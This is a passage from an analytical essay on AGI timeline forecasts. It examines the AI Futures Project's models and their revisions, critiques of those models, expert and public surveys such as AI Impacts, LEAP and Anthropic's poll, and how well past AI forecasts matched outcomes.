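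The speed-up of 25 is also a guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated it in three ways, which gave 417, 26 and 24, and set aside the 417 as too high. The two lower estimates rely partly on small surveys, including one of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment.

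### A curve that reaches infinity

In 2025 the writer titotal published a long critique of the model used to forecast the superhuman coder. The main objections were that the steeper curve had little evidence behind it and that the results depended so little on the data.

The original numbers show why. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less time, all the doublings together take

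4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

On this steeper curve, AI reaches an infinite time horizon in December 2028, whatever its starting horizon. If the best model of March 2025 had managed only 15-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, a ten-year horizon would arrive 27 months later with steady doublings, but less than four months later on the steeper curve. A forecaster who used the steeper curve could therefore be badly wrong about the abilities of current AI and still get nearly the same date.

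Lifland answered that the two assumptions are linked, so anyone who assumed a much shorter starting horizon should also think the steeper curve less likely. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, he and his colleagues conceded that a graph they had shared on social media didn't represent the model's typical results, and they dropped one of their arguments for the steeper curve. They also argued that people can't avoid guessing about AGI, because decisions such as whether to go to law school depend on it.

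That is a fair defense of making a forecast but a weaker defense of this model, because a simulation's output can look like a finding even when its inputs are guesses.

Lifland had already changed the model in May 2025, after suggestions from another reader. The new version made the steeper curve more likely as horizons grew and accounted better for diminishing returns to research. The trend method's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the gap method's from December 2028 to March 2030. In December 2025 the group disclosed a coding error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. In one example, the speed-up halfway to that milestone came out as 3.06 instead of 1.87. The error had moved the gap method's median by about nine months.

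METR's later measurements don't settle which curve is right. Starting from one hour in March 2025, steady doublings give a horizon of about 22 hours by November 2026, and the steeper curve gives about 48. METR's figure of 27 hours is closer to the steady-doubling curve, but a margin of error of a factor of two would include both.

### The new model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced these methods in December with one simulation that runs from the present to superintelligence. It tracks effective compute, or computing power adjusted for software improvements. In the simulation, people and AIs do the research together, and effective compute grows faster as AI takes over more of the coding and gets better at choosing experiments. The new model put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had.

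*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the approach back to Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, based on the computing power of the human brain. In 1999 he changed his prediction to 2040.

The first milestone also changed, from the superhuman coder to the Automated Coder. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would keep if it had to choose between the AI and all its human software engineers. This is somewhat easier to reach than the superhuman coder, which had to be 30 times as fast. A company is unlikely to face exactly that choice, so people will have to judge when AI has reached the milestone.

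At first the model still used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. By August 2026 its builders doubted this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it's unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

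In a simplified version, the excess of uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would raise uplift to 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The result depends heavily on the current uplift, and people who have tried to measure it disagree.

| Current uplift | Where the figure comes from | Automated Coder arrives |
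|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | The low end of a METR study, which METR thought was biased downward | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | A survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate it | Autumn 2027 |

### Every revision since April 2025

The table shows the group's median forecasts, as published or as later listed on its own pages. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group now calls this Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI.

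| Date of statement | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | | 2030 | Jurkovic: 2028; FutureSearch: 2033 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder (model results only) | | February 2029 and March 2030 | |
| July 2025 | AGI | | 2033 | |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | | |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 | |
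| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| April 2026 | AGI | About 1.5 years sooner | About 1.5 years sooner | |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Halstead: January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | | |
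| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | All co-authors: likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | AGI | 35% to 65% chance before 2028, across the authors | | |

Kokotajlo's dates moved later for most of a year and then moved earlier again. Only part of this movement reflects news about the speed of AI progress. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that in April 2026 he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated rate of one doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the total shift.

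The rows aren't fully comparable either. Forecasts since August 2026 assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, while earlier ones were unclear on this. The definition of the superhuman AI researcher has also changed. It originally had to be 30 times faster than the best human, but is now roughly an AI workforce that a company would choose over the world's best researchers working without AI.

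The Guardian's January 2026 report, "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", shows how easily such dates get mixed up. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the newspaper compared the scenario's most likely year with a result from the new model that is closer to a median. It also presented that result as Kokotajlo's view, though the website was showing Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo's own AGI median had moved by less than three years, from 2028 to December 2030, whereas comparing the scenario's 2027 with Lifland's median of 2035 would give a delay of eight years.

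The group also mixes different milestones in its own list of Kokotajlo's past AGI medians, which includes a 2020 forecast of a "point of no return" and a 2023 forecast of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs.

### The jump in November 2026

The latest revision came mostly from one report, for which METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("A former OpenAI researcher changes his tune") reports that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the tests' difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

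Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, combined the two figures. The extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. This speed-up came five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before the update, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

They then tried several ways of estimating when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7x speedup gave a median of February 2027, while extrapolating from what staff say about their own productivity gave mid-2028. Most of the other methods gave dates in the second half of 2027. This agreement is limited support for the dates, because several of the methods depend on the same evidence from one company. If AI caused half of the extra speed instead of 80%,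 the speedup would be 1.45x.

Others had already expected something similar. In May, Clark (2026) estimated a more than 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 (*Import AI 455*).

### How fast one level follows another

People who agree on when AI will automate coding can still disagree by decades about when later milestones will arrive. Much of this disagreement concerns the returns to research, which Kokotajlo and Lifland call r. Each time the total research effort doubles, the value of the AI researchers' work doubles r times. In the simplest case, where AIs do all the research on a fixed supply of chips, each doubling of the total effort takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before.

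| r | Who estimates it | Time for each doubling of research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Invented example of a value below 1 | 23% longer than the last |
| 1.2 | Tom Davidson, more recently | 13% shorter |
| 2 | Tom Davidson in 2022 | Half as long |
| 4 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | An eighth as long |

When AIs do all the work, progress keeps accelerating while r is above 1 and slows down once r is below 1. Everyone expects r to fall eventually. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think it is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the experiments and data that research needs.

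Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that most estimates of r count only how much less compute new methods need to match old results. They think new methods also achieve results that old ones couldn't with any amount of compute, just as no amount of study would make the chess champion Magnus Carlsen as good as the best chess program. This is a reasonable argument for a higher r, but it doesn't show that r is 4.

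The need for experiments limits the speed-up too. If coding took half of researchers' time and AI made it instant, research would go only twice as fast. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* bases its objection on this kind of bottleneck, though its author later conceded that the argument depended mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that an AI could learn more from each experiment by choosing much better ones, even if they still took as long to run.

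The AI 2027 forecast accounts for a shortage of computing power. Researchers who think 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought, and the forecast assumes this cuts their 30-fold advantage to about 7-fold. Critics doubt that the effect would be so small. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* points out that by the end of the scenario, research is going 2,500 times as fast as it would without AI, which is nearly seven years' worth of progress every day. The August 2026 version of the forecasting model moved slightly toward the critics' view. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, it now includes the time needed to train a new AI model before anyone can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast transitions less likely.

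An AI that is superhuman at AI research might also not become capable at everything else. It can test a new training method on a cluster of chips within days, but finding out whether a drug works takes months of testing on patients. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's report is evidence only about the automation of AI research, so people who expected progress to stall for lack of data from other fields have no reason to change their minds. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of Anthropic's acceleration.

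In the 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that this disputed step, extending superintelligent research ability to all cognitive tasks, would take about half as much progress as the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher, since many of the skills would transfer. Lifland has since adjusted his forecasts for this period to be faster than the model's output, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. Tadepalli's objection seems strongest here, because neither time horizons nor Anthropic's index measures how well skills transfer to work that needs slow physical trials.

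### A delay of two or three days

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also backed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to improve the next one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the group's model to estimate the effects of these measures.

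| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run, while research continues | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period throughout the transition | 2 weeks for the superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks for TED-AI |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period for every improvement | About 2 months for the superhuman AI researcher, 3.5 to 5 months for TED-AI |

The first figure looks far too precise. In August, Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. No one will be able to identify the day when a company would first rather lose its human researchers than its AIs.

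But the difference between two dates can be more certain than either date. Lifland compares simulated futures with and without the delay, so uncertainty that affects both largely cancels out. The vagueness of the milestone cancels out less. The 14-day waiting period delays TED-AI by twice as long as it delays the superhuman AI researcher, so the length of the delay depends on which level counts as dangerous.

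The estimate also depends on how the forecasting model works. Research continues during the six weeks, so the delayed AI model can presumably start with better methods and make up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than the forecasting model's figure. He can reasonably conclude that a single six-week delay slows progress much less than a lasting 14-day waiting period, but the difference between two days and three is too small to be meaningful. Someone who thinks AI progress depends mainly on large training runs would expect a delay much closer to the full six weeks.

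## Expert surveys and the wording of the level

The AI Futures Project's dates come from a handful of forecasters. Surveys ask hundreds or thousands of people, so their results depend less on any one person's hunches and more on the wording of the question. Survey dates can differ because respondents have different capability levels in mind or expect a different pace of progress, or because different kinds of people choose to answer.

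### Every task or every occupation

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts emailed researchers who had published the year before at six leading AI venues and offered them $50 each to take a survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 replied, about 15% of those the emails reached.

Most questions went to a random subset of the respondents. For one question, 1,714 people estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For another, 774 people estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions concerned feasibility, not adoption, and excluded work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would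 be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116.

That gap goes in the wrong direction, because an occupation consists of tasks. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation too, so full automation should come first or at the same time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers in the 2016 round also dated full automation far later than machines that can do every task, giving it a 50% chance only after 122 years.

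Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Some people may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or estimated when AI would be adopted, despite instructions not to.

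The warm-up is probably an important part of the explanation. People who have just named the job they think is hardest to automate will tend to base their date for full automation on that job, whereas "every task" doesn't bring a particular task to mind. Worry about disruption would have to be very strong to explain 69 years by itself.

The forecast also depends on how AI Impacts combined the answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so 2047 is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. Respondents who think a level will never be reached permanently lower this average. If a fifth of respondents said "never", the others' curves would have to average 62.5% for the combined forecast to reach 50%.

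The forecast for full automation of occupations rises from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a percentage point a year. The forecast for every task rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or two points a year. If respondents became ten points more confident, the 50% date would move about 20 years earlier for occupations and about five years earlier for tasks. The disagreement is still large but looks less strange when the two forecasts are compared in the same year. In 2047, the forecast for tasks is 50%, and the forecast for occupations would be about 15% if it rose steadily.

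### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts also tested the format of its questions. It asked a random half of the respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asked the other half for the probability that the milestone would be feasible within fixed periods, such as 10 and 20 years.

Respondents all read the same definition of machines that can do every task, but were randomly assigned to name either a year or a probability. Those who named a year put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who named a probability put it 34 years away. A person might feel that 20 years is about right for an even chance, yet answer "30%" when asked how likely the milestone is within 20 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. The 2047 date is a compromise between roughly 2040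 and 2057.

The table shows how the combined forecasts changed over three rounds of the survey.

| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Question format can't explain that shift, because even the format that produced later dates in 2023 gave a shorter wait than the two formats combined had given in 2022. The 2023 survey also covered more venues, but researchers from the two original venues gave much the same answers as everyone else.

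Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less than those for the distant, general level. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average change of one year.

### A level that a panel has to recognize

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same group of people, a panel known as LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and members of the public.

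The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey round held from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, both assuming that it arrives this century. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Sam Altman had said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidency.

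These medians are close to the 2047 of the AI Impacts survey, but they refer to a different level.

| | AI Impacts, every task | LEAP, AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | All tasks, including physical ones | Non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Performance | Better than human workers | Better than the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of those tasks |
| Cost | Lower than a person's | Up to five times a person's |
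| What counts as arrival | Machines could do it | Most panelists agree that a commercial system does it |
| Assumption | No major disruption to science | It happens before 2100 |

The LEAP level allows a higher cost, leaves out plumbing and surgery, and allows failure on a tenth of the tasks. The 90th percentile may be a higher bar than "human workers", but overall the level sounds easier to reach. The experts nevertheless gave a slightly later date for it, even after two and a half years of rapid progress.

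Part of the reason may be what counts as arrival. A laboratory could have a suitable system some time before it sold one, and panelists would then need convincing evidence about every desk job from accounting to law. The experts may also expect slower progress than the researchers of 2023 did. The published medians aren't enough to separate these explanations.

A footnote in the institute's article gives a second definition of the milestone, as AI that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best human is harder to beat than the 90th-percentile professional, but "the vast majority" of tasks could leave out a whole occupation. It isn't obvious which version would be met first.

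The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented predictions of a panel's opinion as if they were ordinary probabilities. The institute revised the text after readers pointed out the error. The writer titotal, who had criticized the *AI 2027* model, also published an explanation of it. For example, a panelist might be certain that progress will be slow but expect a fifth of her colleagues to choose "moderate". She would predict that 80% of the panel will choose "slow", although her own probability of slow progress is 100%.

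The 2026 round also repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, which is more informative than the change in the average because the scale is ordinal.

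### What "if it happens this century" does to a median

For the LEAP question about AGI, panelists first gave the probability that most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the median expert said 80%. They then gave a date, assuming this would happen. The experts' answers put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier, 50% on 2050 or earlier, and 75% on 2065 or earlier.

The assumption removes every future in which AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplication puts those futures back:

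overall chance by a given year = chance of AGI before 2100 × chance by that year if it arrives before 2100

| By the year | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance in the middle column reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the experts' median without the assumption would be about 2057. This is approximate because the 80% and the dates are separate medians that may come from different experts.

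The assumption can hide much larger disagreements. Two forecasters might both give 2050 as their median if AGI arrives this century, but one thinks there is a 95% chance that it will and the other thinks 20%. Their overall chances of AGI by 2050 are then 47.5% and 10%. The second forecaster has no overall median before 2100, but a table of conditional medians would list 2050 for both.

### When "unlikely" isn't a date

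A panel of 24 researchers produced the 2025 report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and a survey of 475 people accompanied it, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. One question asked how likely it was that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI, without reference to dates, and 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely" (van der Weij, in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*).

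The question was about a method rather than a date, though people sometimes cite the result as evidence that AGI is far away. A respondent in the 76% could expect someone to invent a better approach within three years and reach AGI soon afterwards. That respondent would expect AGI earlier than someone who thinks scaling will work but take until 2060.

"Current approaches" is also open to interpretation. The survey took place when models that reason at length were new. Respondents who expected much of the progress that followed could still have called scaling a failure if they saw these models as a new approach, but not if they saw them as more of the same. The AAAI panel thought the problems were more fundamental, and pointed to weak long-term planning and the inability to keep learning.

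The word "unlikely" is vague too. In the AI Impacts survey, it meant a probability of 10% to 40%. If AAAI's respondents used it similarly, many of them thought scaling had a substantial chance of success.

### The same threshold, a different pace

Disagreement about pace is easiest to see when everyone is forecasting the same threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Members of the public may not have known much about METR's tasks, but they had little freedom to choose a different level because the question specified one.

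The experts placed AGI 20 years after the eight-hour programming tasks. They evidently think a model can do a full day of programming and still be far from outperforming professionals at every desk job.

The LEAP experts and the AI Futures Project also disagree mostly about how fast AI will progress. The project's forecasters gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. The LEAP experts gave only a 20% overall chance by 2039 to a level that sounds somewhat easier, so the difference in wording should have made their date earlier. Some of the disagreement may reflect new evidence, since the LEAP round ended six months before METR's report on Anthropic.

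Even experts who use the same definition and evidence are unsure. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the expert panel's forecasts came from disagreement between people, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty.

In Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and the company's staff what AI would be able to do. These two groups probably differ more in their experience of AI than any two groups of experts.

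| Expectation for 2030 | US respondents | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work | 5% | More than half |

The figures come from the company's August 2026 poll of 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, according to the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) ("A study of differing expectations of AI progress by 2030"). Both groups considered eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and said when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

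That agreement suggests the two groups had similar standards in mind but expected different rates of improvement. The evidence is weaker for the Nobel-level discovery. People with a strict standard for such a discovery and people with a loose standard could agree that AI hadn't made one yet, but give different answers for 2030 because the loose standard is easier to meet.

Answers to the question about people's own work depend on their jobs as well as on how fast they expect AI to progress. An Anthropic programmer and a roofer could have identical views about AI and still give very different answers, because their jobs differ. Only the question about discoveries had the same target for both groups.

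Sacher and colleagues also found that 26% of US adults who use AI at work said it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. People who already save that much time may find it easier to imagine much faster progress. Anthropic's staff also work for a company whose success depends on that progress.

A smaller difference in format also affected the comparison. US adults could answer "don't know", and the researchers left out those answers, which made up 12% to 21% of responses to each question. Anthropic's staff could only skip a question. If 21% of adults chose "don't know" about the Nobel-level discovery, then the 39% of remaining adults who said yes were about 31% of everyone asked. Even if all the undecided adults had said yes, the total would have been only 52%, so the missing option can't explain the gap with the staff's 91%.

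### Who chooses to answer

A survey can be perfectly worded and still give a misleading date if enthusiasts are more likely to reply. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 170 people working in AI in 2012 and 2013, but only 29 were among the field's 100 most cited authors. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the group most eager to respond was researchers specializing in AGI, who might be predisposed to expect it early.

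AI Impacts tried to avoid this by keeping its invitation vague and paying people for their time. It also compared a sample of 369 people who replied with 589 who didn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person it contacted, those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely, and those in Asia were 84% as likely. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, so people with a special interest in the subject didn't dominate the sample.

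Forecasts differed significantly by region but not by citations. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than the others did. Researchers in Asia had a lower response rate, but this could have had only a small effect on the average date. If half of the researchers contacted had been in Asia, they would have made up 42% of the respondents. Restoring the missing eight percentage points would move the average by roughly 0.08 × 11, or 0.9 years, far less than the 17 years between the two question formats.

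That check covers only the researchers AI Impacts invited, and the choice of whom to invite can matter more. Two-thirds of AAAI's respondents were academics and 19% worked at companies. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, who may know more than computer scientists about how slowly businesses change but less about how AI models work. Anthropic's online sample of US adults left out people who don't use the internet, and its other sample included only people who had chosen to work at an AI company.

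## Public forecasts checked against what happened

Nobody can yet check the survey dates for AGI, but many short-range predictions have come due. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of such predictions with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts had done better but still underestimated it, and that mostly only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, by a small margin. Someone who took a leader's "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done quite well.

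Many of the predictions come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (difficult programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
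| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most of the panel's but still far too low. He compared middle estimates with outcomes rather than using a scoring formula. For his own five formal forecasts, he also checked whether the outcome fell within the range he had given. Three did or seemed on course to, and the two misses were the benchmarks. His only forecast that may prove too high is $225 billion of annualized revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026. Even *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

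Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also added percentage points where he should have thought in proportions. On the scale ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), where s is a benchmark score, a rise from 2% to 4% is 0.71 and one from 10% to 20% is 0.81, while one from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. Scores that have just risen from 2% to 4% may therefore later rise from 10% to 20% in the same time.

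AI's progress in mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced its proposed solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. According to Murphy and colleagues, LEAP's experts had given a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted this progress, and Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

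### Which forecasts get counted

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite result. The website tracks prominent predictions about AI. Of the five it had graded by early September, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was right. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

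The Ledger selects the most loudly made predictions, which are usually bold ones. It also grades them as right or wrong, so a prediction that comes true nine months late is a miss. Todd would call the same prediction slightly optimistic. His standard is more useful to someone planning for the next decade, but the Ledger's is more useful to someone who signed a contract because of the predicted date.

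Todd's "almost everyone" is also too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against a result of 40.7%. Respondents were somewhat low on OSWorld, a test of computer use (60% against 72.6%), and 20 points low on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. They expected a higher FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 than Todd, months later, expected for the end of 2026.

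Superforecasters seem to have lasting trouble forecasting AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 questions from a 2022 tournament on existential risk. Participants underestimated how well language models would do on several benchmarks, and the superforecasters were furthest off. Their skill comes largely from predicting politics, where it usually works well to assume that things will stay roughly the same.

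The direction of the error also depends on what people forecast. An analysis published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that participants in an earlier forecasting tournament underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. This time, forecasters underestimated revenue.

### From benchmarks to broad levels

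A record of benchmark forecasts is mainly evidence about the pace of AI progress, and shows much less about how far away AGI is.

The errors were also smaller for measures closer to ordinary economic life. On FrontierMath, AI almost reached Todd's 2030 score more than three years early. It reached the three-hour time horizon eight months early, and the two companies passed the superforecasters' revenue figure at least five months early. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The comparison is rough because the forecasts covered different lengths of time, but it suggests that forecasts can be too low on benchmarks without being equally wrong about other measures.

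Suppose an expert in 2026 expects AGI in 2050 and then learns that AI models are improving twice as fast as she had assumed. If she had allowed all 24 years for models to improve, her new date is 2038. If she had allowed only eight years for that, and the other 16 for things that better models don't speed up, it is 2046. Someone who knows only her original date can't tell which correction to make.

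The mathematical discoveries are better evidence than a benchmark score, because nobody knew the answers in advance. They make it harder to argue that AI will do well only on questions resembling its training data. But much of a manager's or a novelist's work can't be checked the way a proof can.

Financial markets offer an outside view of AI progress. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports economists' argument that real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, should rise if AI is about to cause explosive growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies have more reason to borrow. Investors risk money on their forecasts, but they may be as slow to believe in rapid AI progress as superforecasters have been.

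The record of past forecasts of broad levels is lopsided, because until a level is reached, only forecasts that were too early can be marked wrong. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, and Marvin Minsky, who in 1970 expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. These failures seem to count against the optimists, but someone who said in 1970 that AGI would take 200 years could also turn out to be wrong, and it is too soon to tell.

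### Metaculus: a model car and an Atari game

Metaculus, a forecasting platform open to anyone, has tried since 2020 to make forecasts about general AI checkable. A user named Anthony (2020) asked in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* when a single system would pass four tests. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* asks the same about four harder tests, which *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarizes.

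| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test like that of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Winograd schemas, which require working out what a pronoun refers to | A multiple-choice exam covering many fields |
| School or job skills | The mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 90% on a set of coding questions of the kind used in job interviews |
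| Something different | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge | Assemble a large model car from written instructions |

The next table shows the median forecasts. The figures up to 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

| When people made the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
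| About 2022 | October 2042 | |
| 2023 | January 2026 | |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Early December 2026 | | April 2030 |

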